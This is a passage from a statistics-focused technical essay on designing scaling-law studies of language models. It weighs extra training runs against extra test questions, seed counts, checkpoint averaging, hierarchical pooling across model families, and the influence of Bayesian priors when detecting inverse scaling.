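If the researcher knew that the noise was 2.2 points, a slope of 1.9 points per step would be enough. In a study with five sizes, a good estimate of the noise from other training runs can therefore help as much as training several more models.

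### Comparing designs

Suppose that run noise is 2 points and that the correlation between any two models' answers is 0.5, as before. Pairing then halves the variance from the choice of questions, and the noise that matters for the slope is 2.5 points per score. Here are several changes to the design of the running example:

| Design | Standard error of slope | Degrees of freedom | Slope detected with 80 per cent power |
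|---|---|---|---|
| Five sizes, 0.1 to 10 billion, 500 questions | 1.6 | 3 | 6.8 |
| Four sizes over the same range | 1.7 | 2 | 9.6 |
| Eight sizes over the same range | 1.4 | 6 | 4.6 |
| Five sizes, 0.01 to 100 billion | 0.8 | 3 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 questions | 1.4 | 3 | 6.1 |
| 5,000 questions | 1.3 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Second run at every size | 1.1 | 8 | 3.6 |
| Second run at the four smaller sizes only | 1.3 | 7 | 4.2 |

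*Slopes are in points per tenfold increase in parameters. The running example's observed slope is −4. The calculations assume a straight trend and equal noise at every size.*

A wider range of model sizes and a second set of runs help most. The formula leaves out two drawbacks of a wider range. Developers are more likely to change the training recipe between very small and very large models, and the trend is less likely to stay straight.

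Retraining every model except the largest, as in the last row, makes smaller slopes detectable with little extra computation. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, note that computation grows with the square of model size if the training data grows in proportion. The 10-billion model therefore takes 91 per cent of the computation in the running example, and retraining the other four adds only 9 per cent. The smallest detectable slope falls from 6.8 points to 4.2, mostly because the extra runs improve the estimate of the noise. But if the largest model is noisier than the others, the smaller models' runs will make its score look more certain than it is.

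### Another run or another thousand questions?

For comparisons between models that answer the same questions, the variance of the average score at one size is

(run variance + item variance / n) / s,

where n is the number of questions, s is the number of runs, and the item variance is what remains per question after pairing. Extra questions reduce only the second term, but extra runs reduce both. With one run per size and run noise of 2 points, even an endless test could not detect a slope below 5.4 points per tenfold increase.

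If a researcher has one run per size and run noise is 2 points, a second run is more useful than another thousand questions once the test has about 200 questions. The threshold is about 450 questions for run noise of 1 point and 70 for run noise of 4 points. Above 1,000 questions, a second run is always more useful, because it halves both the run variance and the item variance, whereas another thousand questions at most halve the item variance. This comparison ignores cost, and a thousand questions are usually much cheaper than a training run.

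Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, measured three kinds of variation in small agents that search a grid for a red ball: between seeds, between maps, and between repeated attempts by the same agent. The study trained two kinds of agent with 30 seeds each and tested every trained agent three more times on the same maps, which serve as the test items. Detecting a 10-point difference in the final success rate took about ten seeds per kind of agent, but that calculation uses the normal distribution instead of t, so the real requirement is nearer twelve.

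Reveron-Fonseca also examined a common yes-or-no summary, whether an agent had "acquired" the task. Random variation in the tests accounted for 76 per cent of the differences between runs on this measure, and detecting the same gap would take about a hundred seeds. Scaling studies that classify each model as passing or failing a task similarly get noisier results and need more seeds, because they discard the score.

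### What fresh seeds can reveal

A trend from one seed can look convincing, as a case from an image-understanding competition shows. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, Hoque and Hossain (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to pick the one true statement out of three about a picture. They varied the number of training examples rather than model size, but the problem is the same.

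| Training examples | 2,000 | 2,348 | 2,600 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, original seed (per cent) | 4.9 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Average of three new seeds (per cent) | 3.97 | 4.03 | 4.07 | 4.07 |

With the original seed, errors fell steadily up to 2,600 examples. The first drop was significant in a paired comparison on 1,000 questions (95 per cent confidence interval 0.1 to 2.0 points). With new seeds, the curve was flat. The interval had correctly measured the difference between two trained models, but that difference was unrelated to the amount of data.

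The new runs at 2,000 examples had a standard deviation of only 0.12 points, yet the original run was 0.9 points from their average. Three seeds were enough to show that the trend was false, but too few to estimate well how far a run can be from the average.

This imprecision affects any calculation of how many seeds a study needs. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) estimated seed noise in speech models from six runs and calculated that detecting a moderate difference in one measure of fairness between accents would take 94 seeds per configuration. Such figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude, according to the paper. With six runs, the 95 per cent interval for a standard deviation extends from 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate, and the required number of seeds depends on the square of the standard deviation. The true requirement could therefore be anywhere from about 40 to 560 seeds.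 The requirement also changed by more than a factor of two between two amounts of training data, so the number of seeds that suits one study may not suit another.

### What intermediate checkpoints add

Averaging the last few checkpoints of a run takes almost no extra compute and can remove the short-term wobble in a model's score, but it leaves the noise from the starting values and data order, which all the checkpoints share. Suppose the run noise of 2 points consists of a lasting part of 1.6 points and a wobble of 1.2 points (their squares add up to 4). Averaging ten checkpoints with independent wobbles reduces the noise to about 1.6 points, and averaging a thousand would barely reduce it further.

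Dividing the number of checkpoints by the design effect from the section on noise gives the equivalent number of independent runs. If errors at different checkpoints of one run have a correlation of 0.8, eight checkpoints are equivalent to 8/(1 + 7 × 0.8), or 1.2, independent runs. The 64 Pythia snapshots in Michaelov and Bergen's regression would then count as about ten independent observations.

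Checkpoints are more useful for estimating a curve that also depends on the amount of training data, as in Chinchilla's formula. They can help estimate the effect of data, but the estimated effect of model size still depends on the number of sizes.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) gets more data points from each model by testing it with different levels of hints. It fits one curve to the smaller models' scores at all hint levels, then predicts how larger models in the same family will do without hints. This is a sensible way to study tasks that small models can't do unaided. But if a small model came from an unlucky training run, its scores could be low at all hint levels.

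### Studies of how to fit scaling laws

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) gives the best-known practical advice. They collected losses from 485 language models in more than 40 families, fitted over 1,000 scaling laws, and checked how well each predicted the loss of the largest model in its family. They called five models "a safe bet" and found that adding more models, even small ones, usually improved the predictions.

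Choshen and colleagues also found that using checkpoints from all but the very beginning of training, instead of only the final losses, greatly improved the predictions. For some families, including OPT and Pythia, leaving out the first 10 billion tokens reduced errors from above 15 per cent to between 4 and 10 per cent.

They wanted to forecast loss, and considered an error of 4 per cent about the best anyone could expect, because changing the seed alone can change loss by up to that much. Five models may be plenty for such a forecast but far too few to show that accuracy declines on a 500-question test.

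Choshen and colleagues recommend training more sizes instead of repeating the same ones, because each new model varies both the size and the seed. For estimating the slope alone, the two options are close. Over the running example's range, ten sizes trained once could detect a slope of 4.0 points per tenfold increase, compared with 3.6 for five sizes trained twice. Ten sizes show the curve's shape better, but only repeated runs can show whether a departure from the trend is real or due to run noise. Choshen and colleagues had this problem when single anomalous models spoiled some of their fits and cross-validation failed to identify those models.

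Lourie and colleagues studied much smaller models, from 4 to 268 million parameters, and found that tuning mattered more than any other choice. At each size they tried many random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and used the best results. With 4 or 16 combinations per size, no scaling law was visible. It became clear at 64 and accurate at 256. Small models were also harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 8 per cent of combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28 per cent at 134 million. If a researcher tries the same small number of combinations at every size, the small models will tend to look worse than they should. This exaggerates positive scaling and can hide inverse scaling, and running extra seeds with the same poor settings won't correct it.

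They then compared independent scaling laws, each based on 128 runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data but diverged at larger sizes, mainly because their estimates of the loss for an infinitely large model varied so much. The runs differed mostly in their settings, with the random seeds fixed. The fits used only the best results, so even 128 runs supplied just four model sizes.

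The formula for a straight line shows why errors grow. The prediction at any position x is a weighted sum of the observed scores, with weights

1/K + (x − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σ(xₖ − x̄)²,

where K is the number of sizes. For the running example's prediction at 100 billion parameters, the weights from the smallest model to the largest are −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. If luck adds a point to the 10-billion model's score, the prediction rises by a full point. The fitted line's standard error at 100 billion is 1.3 times the noise in a single score, three times what it is at the centre of the data.

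Lourie and colleagues suggest using these weights to divide a computing budget, with most runs at the small sizes and most computation at the largest. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (2026) instead proposes choosing training runs one at a time, using the results so far to pick the run that should most improve the forecast. Both designs are meant for forecasting. A researcher who uses the second to test a trend has to account for the influence of earlier scores on which sizes came next.

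A forecast of which design will do better at larger sizes can depend on assumptions about limiting loss. Lourie and colleagues compared two transformer designs, pre-norm and post-norm, which differ in where they put the layers that keep a network's internal values in a stable range. Pre-norm scaled better over the sizes they tested. Their fitted curves predicted that post-norm would eventually overtake it at untested sizes if each design had its own limiting loss, but that pre-norm would stay ahead if both shared one. They chose pre-norm, partly because it was easier to tune and partly because they trusted the curves most near the data.

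### Pooling families and tasks

Researchers who can't add sizes to a model family can borrow information from other families through partial pooling, also called hierarchical modelling. This method lies between no pooling, which analyses each family separately, and complete pooling, which treats them all as one. It assumes that each family has its own slope but that the slopes cluster around a common average. It then moves each family's estimate towards that average, shifting the noisiest estimates furthest.

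Insurers have long used the same arithmetic to decide how much a customer's own record should affect the premium. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (Richman, 2026) gives the weight on that record as n/(n + k), where n is the amount of data on the customer and k is the variance within customers divided by the variance between them.

In the running example, the slope is −2 points per step with a standard error of 0.8 when run noise is 2 points. Suppose slopes on this task average +1 across many other families, with a standard deviation of 1. The family's own data then get a weight of 1/(1 + 0.64), or 61 per cent. The pooled estimate is −0.8, with a 95 per cent interval from −2.1 to 0.4, so the decline is no longer clear. If the standard deviation between families is 3 instead, the estimate is −1.8 and the interval excludes zero.

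The result depends on how much slopes vary between families, which is hard to estimate from only a few families. With four, the 95 per cent interval for the standard deviation of the slopes extends from about 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate, even if each family's slope is known exactly. *Hierarchical Bayesian physics-augmented neural networks for populations of hyperelastic laws* (2026), a study of elastic materials, identifies overconfidence with very few specimens as the main limitation of its hierarchical model. It suggests, among other remedies, a prior that favours wide variation when specimens are few.

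Some methods gain precision by assuming that families respond to scale in the same way. *Sloth* (2024) assumes that families differ only in how efficiently they turn computation into skill, so one model can be enough to estimate a new family's efficiency. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives each family its own starting level on skills such as mathematics but assumes that size has the same effect in all of them. Its model can represent a decline with size in every family on a task, but not a decline in one family while the others improve. Its statistical guarantees require many families, though each may contain only a few models.

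Choshen and colleagues tested a similar shortcut. They took the effect of model size from an earlier study and estimated the other constants for each family. For the OLMo family, predictions from the checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter models were within 1 per cent of the 7-billion model's loss. For OPT, predictions of the 175-billion model's loss were wrong by 15 to 37 per cent, depending on which smaller model was used.

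Partial pooling also suits interactions, where the effect of size depends on something else. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, asked whether larger models show a smaller gap between English questions and the same questions in their original languages. They analysed the open-weight families together because most supplied only one to three sizes. Larger models were more accurate, but the 95 per cent interval for the narrowing of the gap included zero. A regression like this needs a separate level and slope for each family. Without them, it would treat every answer as independent evidence about size, although the answers come from only about twenty models.

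A hierarchical model cannot separate effects that the study design has mixed together. *DEPART* (2026) compared seven models on about 18 benchmarks in 54 languages. It had only one score for each combination, so it left out the three-way interaction, which "would simply re-label noise". In a scaling study with one run per size, a size's departure from the trend likewise cannot be separated from noise.

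### How much the prior decides

A Bayesian analysis can compare a flat trend, a decline and a U-shape directly. Before seeing the data, the researcher states how plausible each hypothesis is and what slopes and curves it predicts. The Bayes factor between two hypotheses is the probability of the data under one divided by their probability under the other. Multiplying the prior odds by this factor gives the new odds.

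To try this on the running example, let the true scores follow a level, a slope and a bend, with noise of 2.5 points. Under the flat hypothesis, the slope and bend are both zero. Under the declining hypothesis, accuracy falls throughout the range, and under the U-shaped one it turns upwards somewhere inside it. The last two need a prior for the size of the slope, here a normal distribution centred on zero, with half that standard deviation for the bend. If all three hypotheses start out equally likely, the results are:

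| Standard deviation of the prior for the slope (points per step) | Declining | U-shaped | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 | 81 | 12 | 7 |
| 10 | 43 | 6 | 51 |

*Per cent. The bend multiplies the squared distance from the middle size, in steps.*

The scores are the same in every row. The widest prior favours the flat hypothesis, although a researcher might choose it to seem neutral. Under this prior, the declining hypothesis spreads its probability over a range that extends to declines of 40 points or more across the model sizes, which the data rule out. This leaves little probability for the modest decline that appeared, which weakens the support for the declining hypothesis.

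The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. With the middle prior, someone who began with 80 per cent on a flat trend and 10 per cent each on a decline and a U-shape would end with 54 per cent on a decline and 38 per cent on a flat trend. The choice of prior matters less when comparing a decline with a U-shape, because the data favour the decline by a factor of between 4 and 7 with all three priors. Even so, someone who began by thinking a U-shape six times as likely as a decline would end up roughly undecided between the two.

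*Hierarchical Temporal Point Process Modeling of Aggressive Behavior Onset* (2025) had the same problem with data from psychiatric inpatients. Its estimates depended heavily on the prior when each patient was modeled separately, and less so when the model was partially pooled. With five model sizes, a Bayesian analysis should report results under several reasonable priors side by side. If those results disagree, the data are not enough to settle the question.

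### Describing a pattern without testing it

Some researchers may prefer to skip the test when they study large models that nobody can afford to retrain. Their argument is reasonable. A p-value describes what would happen if some random process ran again, and no random process chose the model sizes or the families. A developer trained each model once, and those may be the only models that matter to users. Also, with four sizes, a two-sided test on the order of the scores can't reach significance. On this view, the researcher should publish the scores with error bars for the choice of questions and describe what the plot shows, without running a test.

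A version of the sampling objection applies even to large collections of models. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their model families are not a random sample of all possible families. They describe the variation between families with a mathematical model, and their uncertainty estimates are valid only if that model holds. Researchers can use the same reasoning to justify a test with one run per size if they treat the released model as one of many that the same recipe could have produced. This assumption is debatable, but it is explicit, and data from smaller models can help check it.

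The stronger reply is that descriptions usually turn into general claims. "Accuracy fell from 62 to 53 per cent across these five models" needs no assumption about retraining, but "the task shows inverse scaling" leads readers to expect the same of the next model. Leaving out the p-value doesn't remove the noise in the results behind that expectation.

A researcher who can't measure run noise can still report how large it would have to be to overturn the result. In the running example, the slope stays significant at the 5 per cent level if run noise is below about 2.8 points. Calculating this threshold requires no extra training, and a reader who knows how much similar models vary between runs can compare that variation with it.
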